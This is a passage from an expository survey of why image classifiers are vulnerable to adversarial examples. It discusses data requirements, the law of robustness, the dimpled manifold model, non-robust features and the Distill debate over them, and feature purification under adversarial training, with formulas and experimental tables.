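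The proof uses a single perturbation built from z, the best estimate of the vector θ given the training examples. When there are few examples, every entry of z is small. If they are all below ε, the attacker can subtract z from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1, and the two classes can then no longer be told apart from the training data alone. In this model, one perturbation therefore works against every classifier trained on the same data, which is a strong form of transfer. But two classifiers trained on separate small samples would have fit different noise, so an attack on one would do little to the other, whereas attacks on real networks transfer even when the training data differ.

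Experiments support the claim that robustness needs more data. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. On SVHN, a dataset of more than 600,000 house-number images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. Later gains in robustness from training on synthetic CIFAR-10 images also support the claim.

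How much extra data robustness requires depends on the kind of image. In a second model, every input value is exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any ℓ∞ attack with ε below 1, so one example is enough for robust learning too. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on them, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

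The Gaussian model explains less about adversarial training. In the model, a classifier built from a plain average of the examples is robust once there are enough of them, and below that number no training method works. Real networks behave differently. A standard ResNet-50 trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs has 0% robust accuracy, and adversarial training on the same photographs raises it. A shortage of data can explain why robustness carries over poorly from training images to test images, but not why standard training produces almost no robustness.

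### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, looked at the size of the network instead. Their result concerns the Lipschitz constant of a function f, the most that its output can change per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. Suppose that f has p adjustable parameters and fits n training examples in d dimensions so closely that it also fits some of the random errors in their labels. As *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the law, up to logarithmic factors,

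$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where κ measures how far the training error is below the noise in the labels. A smooth fit therefore needs about nd parameters, whereas about n are enough for a fit of any kind. For CIFAR-10, nd is 154 million.

The proof assumes that the data satisfy an isoperimetric condition, which makes a smooth function nearly constant over most inputs. Any one such function is therefore extremely unlikely to match the random errors in n labels. A family of networks must contain an enormous number of different functions for one of them to match, and the number of different functions in a family grows exponentially with p.

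The isoperimetry assumption matters a great deal. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes it, and according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), the resulting bound for general data grows like n^(1/d) for n training examples in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound barely limits how smooth a network can be.

The law fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that very small networks can't learn from PGD images. But it gives only a necessary condition, so a network with plenty of parameters can still be fragile, as standard networks are. It also doesn't apply when a network doesn't fit label noise. If the labels contain almost no noise, κ is close to zero. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network also had little chance to memorise individual labels, because it saw almost every training image only once. The law doesn't predict transfer, because a large Lipschitz constant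 doesn't determine the direction in which the output is sensitive.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain adversarial examples by the shape of the decision boundary. The manifold of natural images can be pictured as a tabletop, with red and blue dots for the images of two classes. According to the model, training first pulls the boundary close to the whole tabletop, like a sheet laid over it, instead of forming the vertical walls one might expect between the colours. Training then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that it passes just below the red dots and just above the blue ones. The other class is then a tiny distance straight up or down from each dot. A perturbation in that direction looks like noise because it doesn't lead towards real images of the other class.

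In this picture, adversarial training deepens the dimples. The boundary has to bend more sharply, which would explain the loss of clean accuracy. The shortest way across it also runs more along the manifold, which would make the gradients more readable. This agrees with Srinivas and colleagues' measurement that as networks become more robust, they first lose sensitivity to changes off the manifold. Shamir and colleagues call the transfer of adversarial examples between networks their main open problem, and hope that the manifold's shape, which is the same for every network, will help explain it.

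They observed both phases of training in two and three dimensions. For CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary. It was already small before training, fell quickly in the first few passes through the data, and then fluctuated. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that networks with random weights can also have adversarial examples, so the first phase may not cause the vulnerability.

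Shamir and colleagues also split adversarial perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part was almost enough by itself to change the network's answer, while the part along the manifold had hardly any effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the manifold has so few dimensions that even a random direction is almost entirely perpendicular to it. Adversarial examples also don't have to leave the manifold, since Gilmer and colleagues found theirs on the spheres themselves. Finally, adversarial training should have little effect far from the training images if it only deepens the dimples, but Engstrom and colleagues found large differences well outside the training budget.

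### The region a network assigns to a class

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* proposes that each class takes up too much of image space. The researchers considered all the images to which a network gives some class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this region, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough. They then measured how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio

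$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where the λⱼ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples varied equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio would be 10. For natural CIFAR-10 images of one class it is about 10, and for a standard network's class regions it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. If a "cat" region spreads this widely, every photograph of a dog should be close to it.

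In a comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension, down to about 250. Most samples from these regions looked like noise. A few looked like dogs, horses or deer, and these came from the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks.

The measurement partly depends on how the researchers drew the samples. Uniform noise varies about equally in all 3,072 directions. If a small change to the noise is enough to make the network confident, the samples will still be mostly noise, and the participation ratio will be close to its maximum. The researchers also found that the regions with the highest dimension were the closest to random noise, but this is much the same fact measured another way.

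Their mathematical model, which treats the region as an ellipsoid, predicts distances much larger than those of real attacks. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to the maximum, its squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50, which is still an ℓ2 distance of about 7, or 14 times the usual limit. The proposal also doesn't predict that attacks will transfer between networks, because two networks could each have a "cat" region near the same photograph but in different directions. It does imply that adversarial training should help if it shrinks the regions, but it doesn't explain why training on tiny perturbations would shrink them. The correlation across the 18 networks would also appear if robustness made the regions smaller, rather than the reverse.

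## Do networks rely on features that predict well but break easily?

Unlike the geometric explanations, the one that Ilyas and colleagues proposed predicts that attacks transfer between networks. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, and a network trained only for accuracy uses them alongside the patterns people see. An attack changes the faint patterns so that they indicate another class, and the network misclassifies the image because it relies on patterns that normally predict the label.

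### Definitions

In formulas, Ilyas and colleagues' definitions assume two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. They shift and scale each feature f so that over the whole dataset its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. For some ρ > 0, the feature is ρ-useful if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

which means that its value correlates with the label. Let Δ be the set of changes the attacker may make. For some γ > 0, the feature is γ-robustly useful if

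$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

where inf takes the worst allowed change for each image. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero, but doesn't meet the second even with γ = 0. The attacker can therefore make it point to the wrong class on average.

Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.3 with the label and an attacker can shift its value by 0.5. The worst-case correlation is −0.2, so the feature is non-robust. If the attacker's perturbation limit were one fifth as large, the shift might be only 0.1, and the feature would be robust.

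In this framework, a classifier takes a weighted sum of its features and returns the sign. Standard training favors features only for their usefulness, whereas adversarial training penalizes reliance on non-robust ones.

### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

Tsipras and colleagues had already built a small mathematical model with both kinds of feature. Each input has one reliable value, x₁, which equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak values, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

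With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses x₁ alone is right 95% of the time, and one that uses a single weak value is right 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak values has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches y 99.87% of the time. Standard training therefore favors classifiers that use the weak values.

An ℓ∞ attacker who can change every value by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift each weak value that far against the label. This moves the weak values' average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and accuracy falls from 99.87% to 0.13%. The same shift only moves x₁ from 1 to 0.94, so its sign stays the same.

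No other classifier can avoid the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. This is because an attacked input of class +1 usually has x₁ = +1 and weak values that indicate −1, and a clean input of class −1 looks the same when its x₁ is wrong. A classifier that gets these rare clean inputs right must get the attacked ones wrong, and the attacked ones are 19 times as common.

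They also proved that, with η slightly larger, a standard linear classifier has more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on x₁ and has accuracy p with or without the attack. In this model, attacks also transfer between classifiers trained on separate data, because the weak values correlate with the label in the same direction in every sample from the distribution, and the attack reverses them.

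It is less clear that the model describes adversarial examples in the usual sense. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker can change the true label. In the example with 10,000 weak values, the weak values typically favour the wrong class by about 66 million to one after an attack, while x₁ favours the original class by 19 to one. Anyone who knew the distribution would relabel the input. The attack counts as adversarial only if the labels come from someone who can't perceive the weak values, as people can't perceive faint patterns in photographs.

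*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) objects that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't intrinsic to image classification. Its measurements suggest that nearly identical images from different classes are too rare to appear in the usual test sets, so a classifier could be both accurate and robust on those sets. Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features don't always force a trade-off. They describe a two-dimensional dataset on which standard training produces a fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and robust.

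Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a model for ℓ2 attacks, in which each class is a Gaussian cloud with mean ±μ and covariance Σ. The best classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ. Suppose the class means are at ±1 in one direction, where the standard deviation is 1, and at ±0.1 in another, where it is 0.1. The two directions are equally informative, and together they allow about 92% accuracy, with weights of 1 and 10. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can completely reverse the second direction but barely affects the first. For a slightly simplified version of the problem and small enough budgets, they proved that adversarial training learns the true means but replaces Σ with

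$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the budget. If 1/λ is 0.1, the weights become 0.84 and 0.73, and clean accuracy falls to about 86%. The weights also line up much better with the difference between the class means (the cosine rises from 0.20 to 0.82), which may be part of the reason why robust networks have more readable gradients.

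### A dataset reduced to robust features

If non-robust features in the data cause the vulnerability, removing them should make standard training produce a robust network. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random, without regard to its label.
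3. Use representation inversion, with 1,000 steps of gradient descent, to bring this second image's representation in the robust network close to that of x.
4. Give the result the label of x, and add it to the new dataset.
5. Train a new network on this dataset in the standard way, and test it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

Whatever the randomly chosen image contributes is unrelated to the label, so the features that the robust network uses should be the main ones that still predict it. As a control, the researchers built another dataset in the same way with a standard network as the filter. These are the results on the ordinary test images:

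| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust dataset produced a considerably robust network, even though it was trained without adversarial examples. PGD with up to 2,500 steps lowered its 48% accuracy under attack by at most two points. The result also held for new networks whose architectures differed from the filter's, so the images weren't simply encoding one network's weights.

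The new network is still much less robust than the filter. Overfitting explains part of the gap. At a budget of 0.25, the network's robust accuracy was 77.33% on its training images and 62.49% on new images made by the same procedure. It fell further, to 48%, on ordinary images because they differ from the ones made by this procedure.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that even this much robustness is real. They rebuilt the robust dataset and found that a network trained on it had only limited robustness under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget. This test is harder, but it also differs from that of Ilyas and colleagues, who trained and attacked their networks with ℓ2 budgets. Robustness in one norm often carries over poorly to another. The contrast with the control dataset still shows that the training images matter, but training on the robust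 dataset doesn't replace adversarial training.

### A dataset that looks mislabelled

The other experiment tests whether non-robust features are useful enough to teach a classifier on their own:

1. Train a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so that every dog gets the target "frog" and every frog the target "horse".
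3. Run PGD towards the target, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that the standard network assigns the image to the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

To a person, the dataset consists of ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images, for CIFAR-10 and for a version of ImageNet whose classes the researchers grouped into nine, such as "dog" and "insect":

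| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row's dataset, dog shapes are always labeled "frog" and frog shapes "horse". A network that had learned from the visible shapes would call an ordinary frog a horse, so its accuracy would be close to zero. The trained network was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and gave the shifted label 16.2% of the time, so it relied mostly on something in the perturbations.

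The experiment would work almost perfectly in Tsipras and colleagues' model. Shifting each of the same 10,000 weak values by 0.06 towards the opposite class, and relabelling the input with that class, would make the weak values predict the new label as well as they predicted the old one. x₁ would have the opposite sign to the new label 95% of the time. The best classifier for this dataset would give the weak values weights with the right sign and x₁ a weight with the wrong sign. It would still be right about 99.4% of the time on unchanged inputs, because the weak values easily outweigh x₁.

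Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with perturbations made on an adversarially trained network, which should contain few non-robust features. As expected, the new network learned from the shapes. When the target was the next class, its accuracy fell to 5.8% and it gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time.

### How shared features explain transfer

If the faint patterns are in the data, two networks trained on separate photographs of the same classes will probably both learn to use them. An attack that reverses the patterns to fool one network then also fools the other, and both tend to give the same wrong label.

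Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the dataset whose images had been perturbed toward the next class using a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from this dataset were also fooled most often by ordinary adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. Five points are weak evidence of a correlation, but the theory predicts this result, and the result would be surprising if the perturbations exploited only defects of the ResNet-50.

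### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published six comments on the work, along with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced them. In the sharpest comment, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful features.

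To turn a dog into a plane, ordinary PGD follows the gradient towards "plane", which may also make the image slightly bluer because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran wanted to remove this useful component. He trained ten more networks on the same task and searched for a change that lowers

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the other ten. The first term makes f choose the target class, and the second keeps the other networks on the correct one. He then measured how often the attacks transferred to a freshly trained network, and repeated the mislabelling experiment with the next class as target:

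| Budget and attack | Success on f | Transfer to a new network | Network trained on the examples: correct labels | Same network: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255, Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2 2.5, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2 2.5, Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attacks fooled the original network almost every time but rarely fooled other networks, and a network trained on them learned only the visible shapes. Standard networks therefore have weaknesses that don't correspond to useful features, and an attacker who looks for them can find them near almost any image.

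Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile directions. Its images are entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass through the data. But once it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels made it fragile by forcing it to bend its decision boundary sharply around individual images, much as Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness would suggest.

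*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies to all the comments on the original paper. It explains that the paper was meant to claim that many, but not all, adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing a network's defects won't remove those. It also points out that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer between networks and that a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features.

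That reply is convincing on transfer, but Nakkiran's results for ordinary PGD also qualify the original result. Ilyas and colleagues' network followed the non-robust features more often than the visible shapes, by 43.7% to 16.2%. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ version, the network followed the visible shapes more often, giving 23.7% correct labels and 40.4% shifted ones. Both networks clearly learned something from the perturbations, but whether the perturbations or the shapes had more influence depended on the attack and the training settings.

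### Leaked robust features and loose definitions

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) questioned the version with random targets. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. Because the new labels are random, the feature is at first uncorrelated with them. The attack then raises the feature's value by 0.1 in every image labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every image labelled "dog". This makes the feature weakly correlated with the new labels, so a network can learn from it. Goh estimated that this effect accounts for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy.

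Leakage can't explain the results of the version with the next class as target. If all cats are relabeled "dogs" and all dogs "cats", the attack moves the feature only from 1 to 0.9 for the cats, so a network that learns from it would label real cats as dogs. Ilyas and colleagues designed that version to rule out leakage. Their control experiment also fits Goh's account, since training on perturbations from a robust network gave 25.2% accuracy with random targets and only 5.8% with next-class targets.

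Goh's other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), concerns the definition. One example adds a large, easily changed but meaningless quantity to a robust feature, such as the outline of a cat. The sum still correlates with the label, and an attacker can reverse it, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature even though everything useful in it is robust. Nakkiran similarly calls the definition vacuous because it makes every dataset contain non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that the definition is too loose, but argued that the experiments show more than it requires. If networks used only such mixtures, the attack would alter just the meaningless part. A network trained on the attacked images, with the next class as their label, would then learn to associate cat outlines with the wrong label and fail on ordinary images.

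Two of the other comments added evidence that networks use patterns people don't notice. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer trained networks on only the finest detail in images and found that the networks could still classify the images. They also asked for research on a wider range of disturbances than small norm-bounded changes, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed. Reiichiro Nakano found that adversarially trained networks work better for style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture. An older network, VGG, does this well without adversarial training. Engstrom and colleagues measured how far a small attack can change each layer's output, and found VGG's early layers almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet.

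### Why a network can learn from perturbations

In the remaining comment, Eric Wallace suggested that the mislabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Call the network that produced the perturbations the teacher, with weights w, and the network trained on them the student. To push an image xᵢ towards a random label tᵢ = ±1 within an ℓ2 budget ε, the best attack adds εtᵢw/‖w‖. Suppose that the student's weights are just the average of each altered image times its label:

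$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i t_i\Big(x_i + \varepsilon\, t_i \frac{w}{\|w\|}\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i t_i x_i + \varepsilon \frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

Because the labels are random, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero as the number of images grows. The second term points in the direction of the teacher's weights. The student therefore classifies ordinary images much as the teacher does, even though its labels did not depend on what the images showed.

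Engstrom and colleagues replied that their theory proposes this kind of distillation. The student copies the features the teacher used, and it does well on ordinary images only if those features are useful there. If the attack had exploited only accidents of the teacher's training, the student would have failed on those images. But w also includes the teacher's weights on robust features, so in this example leakage and the transfer of non-robust features happen together.

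Later work extended the argument to neural networks with one hidden layer. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) analysed the case where the training images are all at right angles to one another. Even perturbations of a few pixels contained enough information about the class for the student to generalise. Under mild conditions, the student's decision boundary matched that of a network trained on normal data, except in certain regions. In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), they dropped the right-angle assumption and instead assumed a very wide network, which allows any data distribution. They proved that the student's predictions then agree with those of a network trained on clean images with correct labels.

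These proofs cover two-class networks with one hidden layer and an untrained last layer. Practical networks agree much less closely, as the drop from 95.3% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 indicates. An earlier result also suggests caution about simple models in general. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proved that a linear classifier can reach perfect test accuracy on two Gaussian classes even when the attacker is so strong that almost all the training data is effectively mislabelled. It also notes that this doesn't happen on CIFAR-10.

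### Are non-robust features parts of visible ones?

The mislabelling experiment shows that perturbations contain useful information, but it doesn't show what that information is. It could be an artefact of the dataset, such as a trace left by the cameras that took the frog pictures. Or it could be a small part of something people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, which look meaningless when an attack adds them faintly to a photograph of a truck.

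Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue for the second possibility and call such features entangled with robust ones. They trained networks on datasets that look mislabelled, so that only non-robust features could help. They then tested these networks on images that had been filtered through an adversarially trained network so that only robust features should predict the label. If the non-robust features were separate artefacts, the test images would contain nothing the networks could use.

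With random targets, the CIFAR-10 network scored 21% to 23% on the filtered images, where guessing gives 10%. Leakage could explain some of the difference. When each class had a fixed wrong target, the network scored only 11% to 14%, but Springer and colleagues had expected less than 10% without entanglement, because the visible shapes should push it toward wrong answers. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the same test gave 22% to 24%, about twice the 11% expected from guessing.

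The ImageNet result is fairly good evidence that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, but the margin on CIFAR-10 is small. The filter can also let fragile features into the images, because an adversarially trained network still uses some of them. Springer and colleagues also found that perturbations made on robust networks transferred better than those made on standard ones. This supports their view, since it makes sense if many networks respond to the same visible patterns and to small parts of them.

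### Do non-robust features help other kinds of learning?

Li and colleagues argue that a feature can predict the label without being real. If someone put a small mark in the corner of every frog picture, the mark would predict "frog" perfectly but have nothing to do with frogs. They propose that a real feature should be useful under several methods of learning.

Li and colleagues compared supervised learning, which uses labels, with three methods that learn from images alone. Contrastive learning trains a network to give two altered copies of an image similar representations, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. For each method, they trained one network on the robust dataset and another on the control dataset built with a standard filter. They then added a linear classifier to each network's representation and divided its accuracy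 by that of a network trained on the original images, so a score of 1 would mean that nothing useful had been lost.

On CIFAR-10, the robust dataset's worst score across the four methods was 0.791, and the non-robust dataset's was 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the robust dataset scored 0.880 with supervised learning, and the non-robust dataset scored 0.645. With diffusion, the scores were 0.861 and 0.141. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

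The experiment limits the claim that these features belong to the data, because whether a network uses them also depends on its training task. But it doesn't refute Ilyas and colleagues, who claimed only that the features help to predict labels. The dataset may also have favoured this outcome. Its images are unrelated to their labels except for faint changes, which carry the features that one supervised network used. Training without labels does little to make a network represent such changes, especially when the task is to reconstruct the visible picture.

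Li and colleagues' results don't explain why supervised networks learn these features so readily. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks learn them because they predict the label and nothing in standard training discourages their use. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* instead attributes the vulnerability to networks storing more features than they have dimensions.

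## Does adversarial training clean up features the network already has?

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute adversarial vulnerability to the way gradient descent builds each neuron, rather than to fragile patterns in the photographs or a shortage of dimensions. In their theory, standard training gives each neuron a sensible feature mixed with small traces of almost every other feature, which they call a dense mixture. Natural images hardly activate this mixture, but a perturbation aimed at it does. Adversarial training removes most of the mixture, a process they call feature purification.

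### Images as sparse sums of patterns

The theory assumes that every image has the form

$$x = Mz + \xi$$

The columns M₁, …, M_d of the matrix M, known as a dictionary, are the patterns that make up images. The vector z gives the strength of each pattern in one image, and ξ is random noise. There are as many patterns as pixel values, and each pattern has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others.

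This is a sparse coding model, which means that almost all of the d entries of z are zero. The remaining entries, about k of them, usually have a size near 1/√k, so the signal Mz has a length of about 1. The label is the sign of the sum of w*ⱼzⱼ over all patterns. The weights w*ⱼ are all of similar size, so every pattern matters about equally.

Suppose that d is 10,000, k is 27 and every w*ⱼ is +1 or −1. An image then contains about 27 of the 10,000 possible patterns, each with a strength of about +0.19 or −0.19, and the sum that decides its label typically has a magnitude of about 1. The calculations below ignore constant factors, so they show how the quantities compare but not their exact values.

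### Why a threshold helps

A linear classifier can compute the deciding sum by taking the inner product of x with Mw*. Because this weight vector has length √d, or 100, an ℓ2 attacker can cancel a sum of 1 with a change of length 1/√d, or 0.01. This change alters each pattern by only 0.0001, but the classifier adds up all 10,000 alterations, nearly all of them in patterns that the image doesn't contain.

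A better classifier would measure the strength of each pattern, replace any value below about 0.1 with zero, and add up the rest. This mostly limits an attacker to the 27 patterns that are present. Their weights have a combined length of √k, or 5.2, so cancelling the sum takes a change of about 1/√k, or 0.19. A change of that length can push only three or four absent patterns past the threshold. The threshold makes the classifier nearly 20 times as robust. It also removes the noise, which adds only about 0.01 to each pattern's value even if the noise has a total length of 1.

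### How standard training adds a dense mixture

Allen-Zhu and Li study a two-layer network that could learn this thresholded classifier:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big[\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot x - b_i\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-w_i \cdot x - b_i\big)\Big]$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so neuron i contributes nothing unless the absolute value of wᵢ·x exceeds the threshold bᵢ. The network has somewhat more neurons than patterns. Its starting weights are random, so some neurons point slightly more towards pattern j than others do. Training strengthens this alignment until these neurons are active almost only when pattern j is present.

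Whenever a neuron is active, gradient descent moves its weights a little in the direction of yx, the image multiplied by its label. How much of each pattern this adds depends on how strongly the pattern goes together with the label:

- The neuron's own pattern j is present, with a strength of 1/√k. It shifts the balance between the two labels by about 1/√k as well, so the average of y·zⱼ has a size of 1/k, or 0.037.
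- Any other pattern is present in only a fraction k/d of these images. The average is therefore k/d times as large, which gives 1/d, or 0.0001.

The neuron ends up with weights of roughly

$$w_i \approx w^*_j M_j + \frac{k}{d} \sum_{j' \ne j} w^*_{j'} M_{j'}$$

and the sum on the right is the dense mixture. In the example, each of the other 9,999 patterns has a coefficient of only 0.0027. The whole mixture has a length of k/√d, or 0.27, and the cosine between the neuron's weights and its pure pattern is still 0.97.

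A natural image changes the neuron's input by about 0.0027 through the mixture, compared with 0.19 through the neuron's own pattern. The effect through the mixture is small because the image contains only a few of the mixture's patterns, and their contributions partly cancel. An attacker can change every pattern slightly so that the contributions add up. A perturbation of length τ then shifts the neuron's input by 0.27τ, 100 times as much as a natural image of the same length does through the mixture.

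With τ = 0.14, the shift is 0.038, too small to activate a silent neuron. But the neurons for all 27 patterns in the image shift the same way, and the shifts add up to 1, enough to cancel the deciding sum. In general, the attack on the mixture needs a length of √d/k². This is less than 1/√k, the length needed to attack the patterns, only if k is larger than the cube root of d, about 22 here. The theory therefore applies to sparse images only if k is above this threshold.

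The mixture has the same direction in every neuron. That direction depends only on the patterns and how they relate to the labels, not on the random starting weights. Two networks trained on separate images from the same source will contain nearly the same mixture, so an attack on one should work on the other.

Allen-Zhu and Li's theory is closer to that of Ilyas and colleagues than their wording suggests. Measuring how strongly an image points in the mixture's direction gives the sum that the linear classifier uses to choose a label. This sum predicts the label very well but breaks under a tiny attack, so it is a useful, non-robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. Their dataset of seemingly mislabelled images would teach a new network exactly this direction. Allen-Zhu and Li consider it only a residue of training, because the network already has purer versions of the same patterns.

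### How adversarial training removes it

In adversarial training, each update moves an active neuron's weights in the direction of y(x + δ) instead of yx. The attack pushes the output away from the correct answer, so yδ points against the gradient of f with respect to the image, which is the sum of the weights of all the active neurons. These neurons have different patterns of their own but all contain the same mixture, so the mixture is 27 times as strong in the sum as in a single neuron.

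Suppose the budget is 0.19. For a pattern that belongs only to the mixture, the attack subtracts about 0.0015 per update and the natural image adds 0.0001, so the mixture shrinks. For the neuron's own pattern, the attack subtracts about 0.02 and the image adds 0.037, so it survives. The subtraction from the neuron's own pattern grows as the mixture disappears, because the attacker then uses the whole budget on the pure patterns. At a budget of about 1/√k, it would equal what the image adds, and training would start to shrink the pattern itself.

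### The theorems

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that gradient descent behaves in this way when d is large and there is enough data. After standard training, the network's clean accuracy approaches 100%, but its robust accuracy approaches zero at an ℓ2 budget of

$$\frac{1}{k^{0.5+10c}}$$

where c is a small positive constant. If adversarial training follows, robust accuracy approaches 100% for every perturbation of length up to

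$$\frac{1}{k^{0.5+c}}$$

The guarantee covers all attacks within the budget, even if training used only the fast gradient method (FGM), the one-step ℓ2 counterpart of FGSM. This is stronger than what researchers see in practice. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network had no robustness to PGD, so the two-layer model leaves out something that can make one-step training fail in deep networks.

For budgets between the two limits, adversarial training in the theorem takes the network from almost no robustness to almost perfect robustness. But this range is narrow, because the limits differ only by a factor of k⁹ᶜ. If c were 0.01 and k were 27, the limits would be 0.14 and 0.19. Real standard and adversarially trained networks differ by more than this. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues' adversarially trained network did far better at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 than their standard one did at 0.25.

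The gap is wider for ℓ∞ attacks. Here the theory also assumes that each pattern is concentrated on a few pixels and each pixel belongs to few patterns. The absolute values of the mixture's weights then add up to about k, so an ℓ∞ attack of size ε shifts each active neuron by about kε and the whole output by about k²ε. This agrees with the theorem, in which standard training fails against attacks of size about 1/k². Adversarial training provably withstands attacks of size up to about 1/k^1.75. With k = 27, these limits are 0.0014 and 0.0031, on a scale where the whole image has length 1. The true limit for a purified network is probably higher than the proven one. Without the mixture, an attack of size ε shifts each active neuron by only about ε, which suggests a limit near 1/k, or 0.037.

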